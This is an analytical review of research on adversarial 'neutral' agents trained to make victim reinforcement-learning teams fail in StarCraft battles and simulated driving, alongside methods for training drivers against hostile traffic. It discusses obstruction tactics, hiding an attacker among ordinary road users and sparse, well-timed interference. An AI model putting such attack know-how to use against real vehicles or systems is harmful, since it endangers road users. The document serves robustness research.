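Because everyone outside the attacker's party follows a fixed policy, the neutral agents can train as an ordinary cooperative team. With the reward estimator, one round of training goes as follows:

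1. The program resets the environment.
2. Each neutral agent receives its observation and a list of the actions open to it, and chooses the one with the highest value.
3. The victims and any third parties act, and the environment moves to its next state.
4. The LSTM estimates the reward for the step, and the program stores it with the neutral agents' observations and actions. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends.
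5. The attacker learns the outcome, sets R and updates the LSTM to reduce the difference between R and the sum of its estimates.
6. The program picks a stored episode, calculates Q_tot at each step and updates the agents' networks and the mixing network.

The published pseudocode leaves out random exploration. In Rashid and colleagues' version of QMIX, an agent sometimes picks a random action, with a probability set by a schedule. Without this, an untrained neutral agent would always respond to the same observation in the same way, and it might never try an action that makes the victims fail. The actual program presumably explores, since QMIX would learn very little otherwise.

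The stored rewards are another weak point. The LSTM estimates them during each episode, and they aren't updated as it improves. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the rewards whenever they reuse an episode. Even then, the agents would be learning from a reward that keeps shifting, and the first estimates come from an untrained network.

After training, the attacker can discard the LSTM and the mixing network. Each neutral agent then needs only its own network and its own view, and it no longer needs information about whether the victims failed.

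### Proposition 2 and its limits

Peng and colleagues' second proposition states that the weights on the failure paths carry over from single steps to the long run. For a given policy π and the two weights used earlier, this means

Q^π(s, a) = 0.7 Q^π_damage(s, a) + 0.3 Q^π_delay(s, a)

where the terms on the right are the expected future damage and delay if the neutral agents take action a in state s and follow π afterwards. If the policy leads to an expected damage of 4 and an expected delay of 10, its value is 2.8 + 3 = 5.8. Peng and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last step, but it also follows directly from the linearity of expectation: the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) derives the same equation in this way.

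The equation doesn't hold if each part has a different best policy. Suppose a neutral marine can either crowd the victims, causing a damage of 10 and no delay, or block their path, causing a delay of 10 and no damage. Crowding is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and blocking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. The weighted sum of the separate maximums is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, but no policy can achieve this because the marine can't do both at once.

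*Q-decomposition*, a 2003 method, learns a separate value for each part of a reward, so it has to avoid this mistake, known as the illusion of control. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that it does so by learning every value under the policy the agent actually follows. The mistake doesn't affect Peng and colleagues' training, because QMIX learns from one combined reward and never maximises damage and delay separately.

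However, they draw too strong a conclusion from the proposition. They say it removes concerns that the weights might be out of line with long-term returns, but it shows only that the same weights apply to both, not that the weights are good. If the weights in the example were swapped, blocking would be worth 7 and crowding 3, and the attacker would learn a different attack.

The proposition is also about each agent's individual Q-value, which Peng and colleagues define as an expected return. But QMIX trains only the combined value to predict the return, and uses the individual values to rank each agent's actions. Rashid and colleagues likewise note that an agent's value in VDN doesn't estimate an expected return by itself. For this method, the proposition therefore makes more sense as a statement about the whole party's return.

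### How neutral the agents are

The neutral agents take no direct part in the victims' task, but they earn a large reward only when the victims fail, so they are as hostile as the blocker in You Shall Not Pass. Even this limited neutrality is hard to maintain in driving, because the suggested ways for victims to fail include collisions. An attacker's car that hits a victim interacts with it directly and breaks the assumed rule against damaging other people's devices. The attacker could keep to the rule by rewarding only collisions between a victim and someone else, but Peng and colleagues don't state such a restriction.

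It is therefore more accurate to call these agents hostile outsiders with limited powers. Their position still matters in practice, because an attacker who can't join the victims' team or enter their match may still be able to use the same road.

Real bystanders also have their own goals, such as reaching a destination, and other drivers might become suspicious of a car that keeps circling the same motorway junction. Peng and colleagues describe their attack as hard to detect, but their reward includes nothing for behaving normally or completing an ordinary journey. An attacker could add a reward for reaching a destination on time. This would show how much harm an agent can do while passing for an ordinary road user, which is closer to what "neutral" suggests.

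### What the attacker still has to find out

The method does not require the victims' rewards, but the attacker must know their task and when it begins and ends. In StarCraft, the game displays the result. On a road, anyone nearby can see a crash or a car driving against traffic, but the attacker can judge whether a car is late only if it knows the car's destination and deadline, which are usually as private as its reward function.

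The attacker also needs this information for every training episode, and there may be millions. As with other adversarial policies, it would probably have to train in a simulator with a working copy of the victims. But a simulator that the attacker controls also contains the full state, so the attacker could calculate the failure-path signals directly and would have little need for an estimator that works from partial views. An attacker that trains in the real system does need the estimator, but it probably can't get enough episodes. The method makes most sense between these two cases, for example on a public game server where the victims play constantly and anyone can join as a third party. There, an attacker could collect many episodes and their results while seeing only what its own units see.

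## StarCraft tests with neutral units

Peng and colleagues tested their attack by adding neutral units, controlled by a third party, to SMAC battles. These units moved at random while the victim team learned to beat the game's scripted army. They then froze the team's policy and trained a few of the neutral units to make the team lose. The neutral units never directly harm the team's army. The team can't shoot them either if it keeps SMAC's standard actions, which only include attacks on enemies, so a marine has to walk around any neutral unit in its way.

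### Five battles

The tests use five maps:

- 1m is a duel between two marines, the game's basic riflemen.
- In 1c_vs_30zg, one Colossus, a tall walking machine whose weapon hits several units at once, has to kill 30 small, fast Zerglings within a time limit.
- In 8m, each side has eight marines.
- In MMM, each side has seven marines, two Marauders (heavier infantry) and a Medivac, an aircraft that heals the others.
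- In 6h_vs_8z, six Hydralisks, which shoot, face eight Zealots, which fight hand to hand.

The first two are the maps that Peng and colleagues designed themselves. Their main results cover four of the five.

| Map | Neutral units | Win rate without attack | Win rate under attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1m | Marines | 100% | 4% | 96 points |
| 1c_vs_30zg | Colossi | 100% | 10% | 90 points |
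| 8m | Marines | 95% | 8% | 87 points |
| MMM | Marines | 96% | 0% | 96 points |

Other comparisons used the map 6h_vs_8z with neutral Hydralisks. The team's win rate there reportedly fell by an average of 90 percentage points, so it must have won at least 90% of its battles on that map before the attack.

Peng and colleagues classify the Colossus map as a single-agent task, the duel as a two-agent competition, and 8m and MMM as cooperative tasks, and they conclude that the attack works in all these settings. However, all four are battles against scripted units in the same game, so the results show that the attack works across army sizes and unit types more than across kinds of task.

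### How a small disturbance can lose a battle

The victim's win rate could fall from 100% to 4% without its behaviour collapsing. *StarCraft+* lists a marine's health as 45 and its damage as 6 per shot, so it takes eight hits to kill one. Two marines that fire at the same rate are evenly matched, and the one that starts firing a shot earlier wins. The trained marine in 1m must have had some advantage, since it won every duel, but a lead of one or two shots would be enough. If its lead was that small, a bystander that delayed it by about two seconds could make it certain to lose.

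Larger battles magnify small losses too. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of ranged combat, each army loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the other. If seven marines meet eight equally skilled ones, all seven die and about four of the eight survive (√(8² − 7²) ≈ 3.9). Delaying a single marine for the whole fight could therefore decide the outcome. This calculation leaves out the trained team's advantage in skill over the scripted army, and the win rate doesn't show how large that advantage is.

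The scripted army is also a very simple opponent. In *SMAClite*, which presents a lighter imitation of SMAC, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) tested what controls the enemy in the original. Changing the game's difficulty setting on three maps did not alter the enemy's behaviour, and neither did removing the computer player. They concluded that the enemy units receive only one order, which is to march to a fixed point, usually where the team starts, and attack anything they meet. In *SMAC-Hard*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) add that each enemy unit keeps switching its aim to the nearest target.

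Most of the team's defeats on 8m are probably deaths rather than timeouts. The map has a limit of 120 steps, according to d4marl's software documentation page, *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*. Each step lasts half a second of game time, so a marine could cross the map about four times before the limit, and the enemy also advances towards the team. Delay could matter more for the lone Colossus, which has to find and kill 30 units. Peng and colleagues don't report how many defeats were timeouts or describe how the neutral units moved.

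A neutral marine could plausibly get the team's marines killed by crowding them. Li and colleagues found in battle recordings that three soldiers win more often when they stand side by side facing the enemy than when they stand one behind another, presumably because all three can fire at once. A neutral marine that pushes the team out of line would reduce the team's firepower without harming anyone directly.

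### Comparing the rewards

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the attack depends on their reward estimator. They compared the estimator with a reward based on the attacks by Gleave and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. This reward, which they call the traditional reward, is the victims' reward with the sign reversed.

| Map | Average fall with the estimator | Average fall with the traditional reward |
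|---|---|---|
| 8m | 80 points | 20 points |
| MMM | 80 points | 15 points |
| 6h_vs_8z | 90 points | 90 points |

The poor result of the traditional reward on the first two maps is hard to explain, because that reward contains useful information. By default, SMAC scales the team's reward so that a win on 8m is worth 20. Based on the bonuses that Michalski and colleagues describe, a loss after killing seven of the eight enemies is worth about 12. An attacker with the sign-reversed reward would get −20 if the team won, about −12 if it lost narrowly and close to 0 if it was routed, so the attacker could learn from partial progress. By contrast, the estimator's training target only distinguishes victory from defeat.

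The rule-based version of the attack did worse than the estimator on 8m, even though it used the full state, and the two did about equally well on MMM. The rule-based version's weights may have rewarded the neutral marines for wounding a team that still won. If so, the failure paths that Peng and colleagues designed guided the attack poorly on 8m, and it did better when it learned from the outcome alone. The tests did not include QMIX with no estimator and the outcome as a single reward at the last step. If this worked as well, spreading the reward over the battle would be unnecessary.

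With two neutral marines on 8m, the attacker needed 2 million training episodes with the estimator and 18 million with the traditional reward. If a battle lasts 30 steps on average, 2 million episodes is 60 million steps, about 30 times the 2 million steps for which victims on SMAC usually train. Gleave and colleagues' robot attack, by comparison, used less than 3% as much training as its victims. Michalski and colleagues timed SMAC at 0.013 seconds per step on a map with as many units as 8m. At that speed, one copy of the game would take about 81 days to run 18 million battles of 30 steps, and nine days to run 2 million. Peng and colleagues may have run many copies at once, or their figures may really be time steps, the more usual unit on SMAC. If they are time steps, the attack would need much less computation.

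### More attackers and harder battles

Peng and colleagues varied the number of trained neutral units from one to three on the maps 8m, MMM and 6h_vs_8z. Multiple attackers did more damage than one on every map, and the attack generally became more effective as their number increased. They warn that a large group is also easier to notice.

The trend could come from cooperation or from having more units in the way. Three neutral marines increase the number of units on 8m from 16 to 19, and they can stand in three places at once without coordinating. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing three attackers that trained together with three that trained separately and three that move at random. Niu and colleagues found that the number of compromised teammates mattered much more than their coordination, and the same may be true of neutral attackers.

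Peng and colleagues also conclude that victims are more vulnerable when their task is harder. They base this on the attackers' training on the same three maps, which they rank as easy, medium and difficult. The attackers took very long to learn on 8m and learned faster on the other two, most steadily on 6h_vs_8z. All three rewards also worked about equally well on 6h_vs_8z, so the team's weakness there seems easy to find.

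This may partly reflect the estimator's dependence on early defeats. A team in a difficult battle probably loses more often while the neutral units are still moving almost at random, which gives the attacker more to learn from, even if a fully trained attacker would do the same damage on both maps. The final results also don't follow the ranking closely. The duel in 1m looks like the simplest task, but the victim's win rate fell by 96 points there, more than on 8m.

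The three maps also differ in unit types, army sizes and styles of fighting, any of which could affect how easily the neutral units get in the way. A cleaner test would keep the eight marines and the neutral units and change only the number of enemies. SMAC already has a map with eight marines against nine.

The result on the hardest map, 6h_vs_8z, is more informative than the others. Ellis and colleagues trained policies without observations, and this is one of the four maps where those policies could not learn to win. The Hydralisks therefore have to respond to what they see, and the attack still beat them. On easier maps, the neutral units may only have had to disrupt a fixed sequence of actions.

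### Confusion or crowding

The tables give one win rate per condition, with no spread across training runs. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend reporting the median and interquartile range of five independent runs. Chance in the test battles can't explain a drop of 87 points, but results could still vary a lot between attackers that started from different random weights. The average drop is 80 points on both 8m and MMM, while the main table shows drops of 87 and 96. Peng and colleagues don't explain what the averages cover, but the main table may show their better runs.

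An attack whose results vary between training runs is still dangerous, because an attacker can train five policies and use the best one. The spread matters more for estimating how much training the attack takes and for comparing rewards. For example, if the traditional reward's runs on 8m ranged from 0 to 80 points, an average of 20 would mean that it sometimes works and that its disadvantage is unreliability.

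More basically, the study has no controls that show how the neutral units cause defeats. The units could confuse the team's networks, as the contorted blocker did in You Shall Not Pass, or they could physically block the team. The second explanation is plausible because StarCraft units can't pass through each other, and Michalski and colleagues describe blocking and surrounding as ordinary tactics. The table lists five controls that would help and shows how to interpret the results of each on 8m.

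| Control | If the team still wins only about 8% | If the team wins about 95% again |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral marines move at random | Having them on the map is enough | The attack depends on learned movement |
| They stand still where the trained attackers usually stand | A fixed barricade is enough | They have to move |
| They replay movements recorded in another battle | They don't have to react to the team | They have to react to the team |
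| They are present, but the team can't see them | They obstruct the team | They work through what the team sees |
| The team sees them but can walk through them | They work through what the team sees | They obstruct the team |

Intermediate results are likely. For example, if hiding the neutral marines raised the team's win rate from 8% to 50%, its responses to seeing them would account for about half of the fall in its win rate. If hiding them lowered the win rate further, the team had been using what it saw to avoid them. Researchers would also have to hide randomly moving marines, because a team used to seeing bystanders may play worse when it cannot see them.

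The last control is easier in *SMAClite*, by Michalski and colleagues, than in StarCraft itself. *SMAClite* already removes dead units from the list of obstacles that other units avoid, so a researcher could remove living neutral units from the same list and leave them visible.

The battles without attack may already provide part of the random control, but Peng and colleagues don't say whether those battles included random neutral units. If they did, the 95% win rate on 8m shows that the team copes with random units, and the fall under attack must come from learned movement. If the map had no neutral units, their mere presence under attack could explain some of the fall. This effect is probably small, though, because the team trained beside random units.

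It is also unclear whether the victims could see the neutral units, because Peng and colleagues don't mention adding entries for them to SMAC's standard observation. Without such entries, the neutral units would in effect have been masked from the start, and the victims could not have directly detected the units blocking them. The units could then have affected a victim only by obstructing it or by changing what its allies and enemies did, so the attack would be weak evidence of how networks respond to strange behaviour.

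The fix depends on whether the problem is confusion or obstruction. Confusion is a fault in the network that more varied training might correct. Obstruction may require better routes, more time or permission to remove the obstacle, and some obstruction may be impossible for any team to overcome.

### A team that has met only random bystanders

Training beside randomly moving units prepares a team poorly for a unit that deliberately gets in its way. A marine moves about 1.1 distance units per step. If it picks a random direction at each step, after 30 steps it is typically about 1.1 × √30 ≈ 6 distance units from where it started, while a marine moving in a straight line travels more than 30, about the width of the map. Because random marines mostly stay near their starting points, the team will seldom have met one that follows it or holds a position in its path.

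The experiment supports the claim that a team can win nearly all its battles among random bystanders and still fail against purposeful ones. This warning is useful because developers do test systems with simple simulated bystanders. But the experiment doesn't show that a team with ordinary, varied experience of other parties would be as easy to defeat. Real bystanders are usually going somewhere, and a team that trained among units crossing the battlefield or guarding a position might have learned to keep its formation around them.

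Peng and colleagues leave for future work whether neutral units trained against one team can also defeat a team trained with a different algorithm. If the units can't, an attacker would need to train them at length against the exact policy it wants to defeat.

### Benchmarks with more varied battles

Later versions of SMAC address some of these problems by making it harder for a team to succeed with one narrow routine. Ellis and colleagues' SMACv2 randomizes unit types and starting positions for each battle. In some battles the team starts in the centre, with enemies on all four diagonals. Policies that ignored their observations failed on every map, so a victim must respond to its surroundings to do well. A neutral attacker would also need a method that works from many starting positions. However, strong algorithms still lose many of these battles, so a team's win rate has less room to fall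 and the estimator would have more early defeats to train on.

Other versions change the opponent. Deng and colleagues let researchers write several enemy scripts and pick one at random for each battle. They also found that learned policies transfer poorly to scripts that were absent from training. *AVA* (2025) has 21 battles, each with three extra enemy scripts written with the help of a language model, including one that rushes forward and one that defends a position. *SLICR* (2026) adds trained enemy teams with frozen policies and separates the opponents a team has met from those it hasn't.

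Li and colleagues go furthest by allowing both armies to learn at once. In their paired battles, which include 8m and MMM, win rates kept fluctuating, and no algorithm performed best on every map. A neutral attacker in such a battle would not have the fixed environment its training relies on, since the opposing army would change as well. Their other mode picks an already trained opponent at random for each battle. The attacker's problem then stays fixed, but it doesn't know which opponent it has, so it needs a disturbance that works against most of them.

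These benchmarks vary the enemy or the starting position, but a test of neutral attackers also needs to vary the bystanders. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the battle the same and changes several features of the opponent's behaviour, so a drop in performance can't come from a new map or army. Researchers could vary the neutral units' number, speed and goals in the same way. They could train a team among some kinds of purposeful bystander, test it among others, and then train attackers against it. If the win rate on 8m still fell from 95% to 8%, the team's lack of practice with purposeful bystanders would no longer be a good explanation.

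## Tests on driving simulators

Peng and colleagues also tested their attack on simulated roads, because they wanted a task closer to real use than a game. They chose Highway-env, an open-source simulator for research on how automated cars make decisions in traffic.

### Neutral cars on a simulated road

Highway-env includes motorways, roundabouts, car parks and junctions without traffic lights. Cars follow a simplified motion model that omits most of the physics of a real vehicle, and the simulator has no cameras or laser scanners. A policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars, or a grid of the occupied parts of the road, and makes decisions such as changing lane or slowing down. Peng and colleagues consider the lack of sensors an advantage, because any failure must then come from the policy's decisions rather than its perception.

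The highway test had three victim cars, three adversaries and two other vehicles. The intersection test had one victim, three adversaries and two other vehicles.

| Scenario | Success without attack | Success under attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100% | 12% | 88 points |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% | 44 points |

Peng and colleagues wrongly state that the attack lowers win rates from at least 95% to at most 10% in every map and scenario. Both driving victims still won more than 10% of the time, and the one at the intersection started at only 72%. The introduction also puts the two drops at 80% and 40%, then at averages of 90% and 45% when it compares rewards. These differences are small and may come from separate training runs. The "at most 10%" claim matters more because it hides how much weaker the attack was at the intersection.

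The paper doesn't define success for the driving tests. Its list of failure paths suggests that a car fails if it crashes, arrives late or drives against the traffic, but the paper doesn't give figures for how often each happened. The highway success rate also depends on whether one car's failure counts as a failure for all three victims. If it does, and the cars fail independently, a group success rate of 12% means that each car succeeds about 49% of the time (0.49³ ≈ 0.12). Each car's success rate would then have fallen by 51 percentage points instead of 88.

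The reward estimator did better than the traditional reward in both scenarios. On the highway, the victims' success rate fell by an average of 90 points with the estimator and 25 with the traditional reward. At the intersection, it fell by 45 and 30 points. The highway result is a little surprising, because the estimator has nothing to learn from until the victims fail, and these victims never failed without an attack. Untrained cars that swerve between lanes probably cause enough crashes for the estimator to start learning.

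In both scenarios, three of the five cars around the victims are hostile. Three cars driving slowly side by side can block a three-lane road, but they would need a fourth to block a four-lane road. Peng and colleagues don't report the number of lanes or say whether the three extra cars were present in the tests without an attack. If they weren't, the attack also doubled the traffic at the intersection from three cars to six, and congestion could account for some of the fall.

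### Adversarial traffic as a training method

Other driving researchers build hostile traffic to find a driving policy's weaknesses and then train the policy to overcome them. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few aggressive cut-ins or sudden stops, so a policy that trains only on recordings gets little practice with them. The usual formulation is

max over θ of min over ψ of J(θ, ψ)

where θ is the driving policy, ψ is the behaviour of the surrounding traffic and J is the driver's expected return. This has the same form as the guarantee v*, except that ψ can only be traffic that the researchers consider plausible.

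*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which solves this problem approximately. ADV-0 trains on 400 recorded nine-second traffic scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, rebuilt in the MetaDrive simulator. One recorded car in each scene becomes the adversary, and a neural network trained on ordinary traffic, called the generator, proposes paths for it. The driver earns reward for progress and speed, plus 10 for arriving, and loses 10 for crashing or leaving the road.

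Training alternates between the adversary (steps 1 to 4) and the driver (steps 5 and 6):

1. The program picks a batch of scenes, and the generator proposes 32 paths for the adversary in each.
2. The program estimates the driver's return for each path. Simulating every path would take too long, so it lays each one over the driver's five most recent trajectories in that scene and checks for collisions and progress. If the scene is new, the driver first drives through it once in the recorded traffic.
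3. The program forms pairs of paths that differ clearly in both shape and estimated return. In each pair, it marks the path with the lower return as preferred, because that path hurts the driver more.
4. The generator's weights change so that preferred paths become more likely.
5. The driver practises in a new scene. The updated generator proposes paths, the program picks one at random, favouring those with low estimated returns, and the adversary follows it.
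6. The program stores the driver's new trajectory for later estimates, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the driving policy. After a set number of steps, the program returns to step 1.

Step 4 borrows direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on human preferences. For a preferred path w and a rejected path l, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l)) ] )

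where G is the generator's probability for a path, G₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original generator, β is a constant and σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before any training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and the generator doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to about 0.22.

In step 5, the program picks a path with probability proportional to exp(−Ĵ/T), where Ĵ is the estimated return and T is a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 0.1 worked best. At that temperature, a path with an estimated return 0.1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. A crash lowers the driver's return by 10, so the program would almost always choose a path predicted to cause one, unless it rescales the returns first.

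The shortcut in step 2 assumes that the driver will repeat a recent trajectory, although a real driver might react to the adversary. To test this assumption, the researchers simulated 12,800 candidate paths in full. The shortcut picked the most damaging of the 32 paths 61% of the time. The driver's return was 29.9 with the paths it picked, 27.6 with the most damaging paths and 43.2 with random ones. The shortcut therefore weakens the attack only slightly.

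The same check compared two goals for the attacker. When the program chose paths only by their chance of causing a collision, the driver crashed in 57% of scenes and failed in another way, such as stalling, in 8%. When it chose paths for a low return, the driver crashed in 51% and failed in another way in 21%. This supports the idea behind failure paths, because an attacker that targets only one kind of failure misses many others.

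### How much the training helps

Driving agents trained with ADV-0 crashed less than agents trained in other ways, including against attackers not used in training. The table shows average results for six reinforcement learning algorithms on 100 new scenes. The last column covers recorded traffic and four kinds of attack.

| Traffic used in training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes averaged over five kinds of traffic |
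|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 32.0% |
| Attacks from a hand-written rule | 20.1% | 28.7% |
| CAT, an earlier method that seeks only collisions | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 24.0% |

Even the best of these drivers crash in about one in six recorded scenes. Some of the crashes may be due to the simulator, because the recorded cars follow their original paths and won't brake for a driver that behaves differently from the person in the recording.

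In a separate test, the strongest attack was the hand-written rule, which steers a car into the driver's path. It made a trained driver crash in about 70% of scenes, compared with 41% for ADV-0. But training against the rule reduced crashes less than training against ADV-0 did. A driver that loses nearly every encounter learns little about which of its actions were better, and the rule produces only a few kinds of attack.

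Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCASim*, trained driving agents on a modified version of Highway-env. The user describes a traffic situation in words, and a language model turns the description into simulator code, using similar examples from real urban intersections. The researchers first trained an attacking car in the resulting scene, then froze its policy and trained the test car to avoid it.

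| Manoeuvre of the test car | Collisions before avoidance training | Collisions after | Timeouts before | Timeouts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 72.7% | 46.1% | 3 | 7 |
| Changing lane | 57.1% | 24.2% | 3 | 6 |
| Going straight | 73.3% | 46.6% | 4 | 8 |
| Turning | 80.0% | 42.8% | 2 | 8 |

The collision rate fell by about 31 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the car became safer without losing efficiency, and describe the number of timeouts as stable. But timeouts at least doubled for every manoeuvre, from 12 to 29 in total, so the car may avoid some crashes by waiting until time runs out. An attacker that only wants to delay the car would then succeed. The baseline car also had no training in avoidance, so the comparison doesn't show how much training in hostile traffic adds to ordinary avoidance training.

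Researchers disagree about whether the attacker should keep learning while the driver trains. In one test of ADV-0 with a single learning algorithm, drivers trained only on recorded traffic crashed 34.4% of the time. The crash rate rose to 37.8% when the attacker learned only from the untrained driver's weaknesses and then stayed fixed, but fell to 25.5% when the attacker kept adapting.

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a driving policy scored higher after training against a frozen attacker than when the two took turns learning. The attacker was first trained against the policy and then frozen while the policy trained against it. On a set of difficult scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded driving, the policy scored 80.05 out of 100. When the two took turns, the score was 78.30, training took 2.35 times as much computation and one of the three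 runs failed.

The difference may come from how well the drivers could drive before training. ADV-0 trains a driver from scratch, so its early weaknesses soon disappear and an attacker that targets them becomes useless. Nie and colleagues start with a policy that already drives well and penalise large changes to it, so its weaknesses probably change less.

### How many cars attack, and when

Nie and colleagues allow at most two attackers in a scene. They control the attackers with a world model, a network that predicts how all the surrounding cars will move. It has learned from driving logs to build each car's path from short standard motions. The researchers label each car as background or attacker and train the network to move the attackers in ways that hurt the driver.

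To choose the attackers, the program first runs the scene with only background cars and lists the cars that could threaten the driver while moving realistically. One learned component picks the main attacker from this list, and a second picks the best partner for it. A third checks whether adding the partner would do any extra harm. If not, the main attacker acts alone.

Two attackers may do much more harm together than separately, which makes it hard to decide how much each contributed. Nie and colleagues solve this by running the scene again with some attackers switched back to background behaviour. If U(A) is the driver's score against a set of attackers A, the credit for attacker i combines two differences:

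individual credit = U(A without i) − U(A)

team credit = U(no attackers) − U(A)

Suppose the driver scores 0.9 with no attackers, 0.7 against the first attacker alone, 0.85 against the second alone and 0.4 against both. The second attacker lowers the score by only 0.05 by itself, but its individual credit is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 because the first attacker does much more damage with its help. The team credit is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

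Peng and colleagues could use the same procedure to test whether their three hostile cars cooperate. They would replace one attacker at a time with a car that drives normally and measure how much the victims' success recovers. If two attackers did as much damage as three, the third would be unnecessary. If success recovered completely whenever any one of them drove normally, the attack would depend on all three.

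The attacks that Nie and colleagues allow do far less damage than the neutral cars. Across seven driving policies, the average score on the difficult scenes fell from 70.24 to 67.46. The score combines safety, progress, comfort and other measures, so this fall isn't directly comparable with an 88-point drop in success. The largest effects were slower progress and shorter times to a possible collision. Every policy did worse, including those the attacker had not trained against, so some of what the attacker learned transfers to other policies.

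Training against the attacker also made the policy better at difficult driving. Its score on ordinary simulations of the difficult scenes rose from 77.45 to 80.05, and its score on a set of rare interactions rose from 34.89 to 40.70. On a random sample of scenes, its score hardly changed. Under attack, the new policy lost 3.14 points, while the original lost 4.15.

An attacker may also need to act at only a few moments. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a car turning left across oncoming traffic in SUMO, a traffic flow simulator. The adversary alters what the driver observes and doesn't control any traffic, so it belongs to the older class of observation attacks. It can act in at most five of an episode's 30 steps, and it earns a reward only if it causes a safety failure such as a crash.

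Attacking five steps was enough to defeat an ordinary driver. With the smallest alterations, the success rate of a driver trained with PPO fell from 100% to 17.83%. Wei and colleagues then trained a driver against this adversary. Because attacks are rare, they stored the attacked steps separately and drew half of every training batch from them. They also penalised the driver for reacting very differently to a true observation and its altered version.

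| Size of the alteration | Success of the new driver | Success of the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 96.33% | 68.00% |
| 0.05 | 95.60% | 48.17% |
| 0.07 | 61.33% | 38.67% |

The new driver is slower, averaging 10.98 metres per second when not under attack, compared with 12.97 for the PPO driver. Some of its safety may therefore come from driving more slowly.

These results suggest that a neutral car could drive normally for most of a journey and interfere only when the victim commits to a turn. That would be much harder to notice than constant obstruction. However, a neutral car can't alter the victim's observations at will, so the experiment doesn't show that five steps of interference would be enough.

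### Keeping the attacks plausible

A generator that only tried to cause crashes could make cars turn around and drive straight at the driver. To discourage this, ADV-0 starts from ordinary traffic and makes harmful paths more likely. In theory, its best attacker chooses each path with a probability proportional to

P₀(path) × exp(−J/T)

where P₀ is the path's probability in ordinary traffic. Suppose T is 1, and one path has a 10% probability in ordinary traffic and leaves the driver with a return of 5. Another has a probability of 0.1% and leaves the driver with a return of 2. The second does more harm, but the attacker chooses the first about five times as often because it is much more common.

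The attacks still become less natural. On a measure where higher scores mean less realistic movement, random paths from the generator scored 9.8, paths chosen for low returns scored 11.4 and paths chosen only to cause collisions scored 12.0. The adversary also follows a fixed path once the scene begins, so unlike a human attacker or one of Peng and colleagues' neutral cars, it can't respond if the driver brakes or changes lane.

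Nie and colleagues trained attackers that respond at every step and build their paths from the same standard motions as ordinary cars. They found that using two attackers in every scene could increase the damage but also made the traffic less realistic. Zhang and colleagues base their scenes on recorded intersections and smooth the cars' paths to remove unnaturally sharp sideways movements.

Peng and colleagues don't describe any comparable limit, so the neutral cars may weave between lanes or stop on the motorway if that makes the victims fail. Such an attack could still work on a real road, because a malicious driver doesn't have to behave normally. Tests that limit cars to ordinary traffic behaviour can underestimate what a deliberate attacker could do, but tests without such limits provide little evidence about the risk from ordinary drivers.

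### Solvable scenarios

Even a plausible attack can make a crash unavoidable, for example when a car pulls out so close in front of the tested car that braking cannot prevent a collision. Counting such crashes as failures makes the tested car's driving policy look worse than it is, and training on them may not improve it.

Zhang and colleagues add a scene to their collection only after the trained car has avoided the attacker in it, so every scene they keep is solvable. But this filter also removes scenes that a better driver could have solved, and these may be the most useful for finding weaknesses.

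Nie and colleagues compare the driver with a reference driver that faces the same attack:

regret = score of the reference driver − score of the current driver

If both drivers score 0.2 in a scene, the regret is 0, and the scene may be very hard. If the reference driver scores 0.8 and the current one 0.5, the regret is 0.3, and the current driver could have done better. But a regret of 0 doesn't prove that a scene is unsolvable, because both drivers may share the same weakness.

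The reference driver's score is fixed during training, so subtracting it to calculate regret doesn't change which actions would improve the current driver's score. It only affects how much weight training gives to the attack by one car and the attack by two. Nie and colleagues check separately that attacks are feasible.

ADV-0 makes scenes where the driver cannot succeed less likely by keeping the adversary's behavior close to that of ordinary traffic and by not always choosing the most damaging path. When ADV-0 always chose that path, the driver learned less. The researchers suspect that the adversary overwhelmed the driver early in training.

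Peng and colleagues do not report checking whether their victims could have succeeded. One could check this by recording the attacked journeys, replaying the other cars' movements and searching for any series of manoeuvres that gets the victim to its destination safely. Even if such a series existed, the victim may have been unable to know in advance which way would be open, as in the two-lane example.

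Testing a second driver would give better evidence of whether the victim's failures were avoidable. At the intersection, the original victim succeeded in 72% of journeys without attack and 28% under attack. A version with a defence called CAMP succeeded in 82% and 44%, so some of the original's failures were probably avoidable. Peng and colleagues report no equivalent test on the highway, so it is unclear how much of the 88-point fall there another policy could have avoided.

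### What the simulators leave out

The simulators differ in what the driver can observe and control.

| Simulator | What the driver receives | What it controls | How other cars move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway-env (Peng and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | Positions and speeds of cars, or a grid of occupied road | Manoeuvres, or steering and speed | By simplified rules, unless a policy controls them |
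| MetaDrive (ADV-0) | Its own motion, its route and a simulated laser scan with a range of 50 metres | Steering, throttle and brake | Along recorded paths, or by rules that respond to the driver |
| SUMO (Wei and colleagues) | 26 numbers describing its own car and the six nearest others | Acceleration and braking only | By a formula for following the car ahead |
| nuPlan (Nie and colleagues) | A map and the recent movements of other cars | Its planned path | Along recorded paths, by rules that respond to the driver, or as a learned model predicts |

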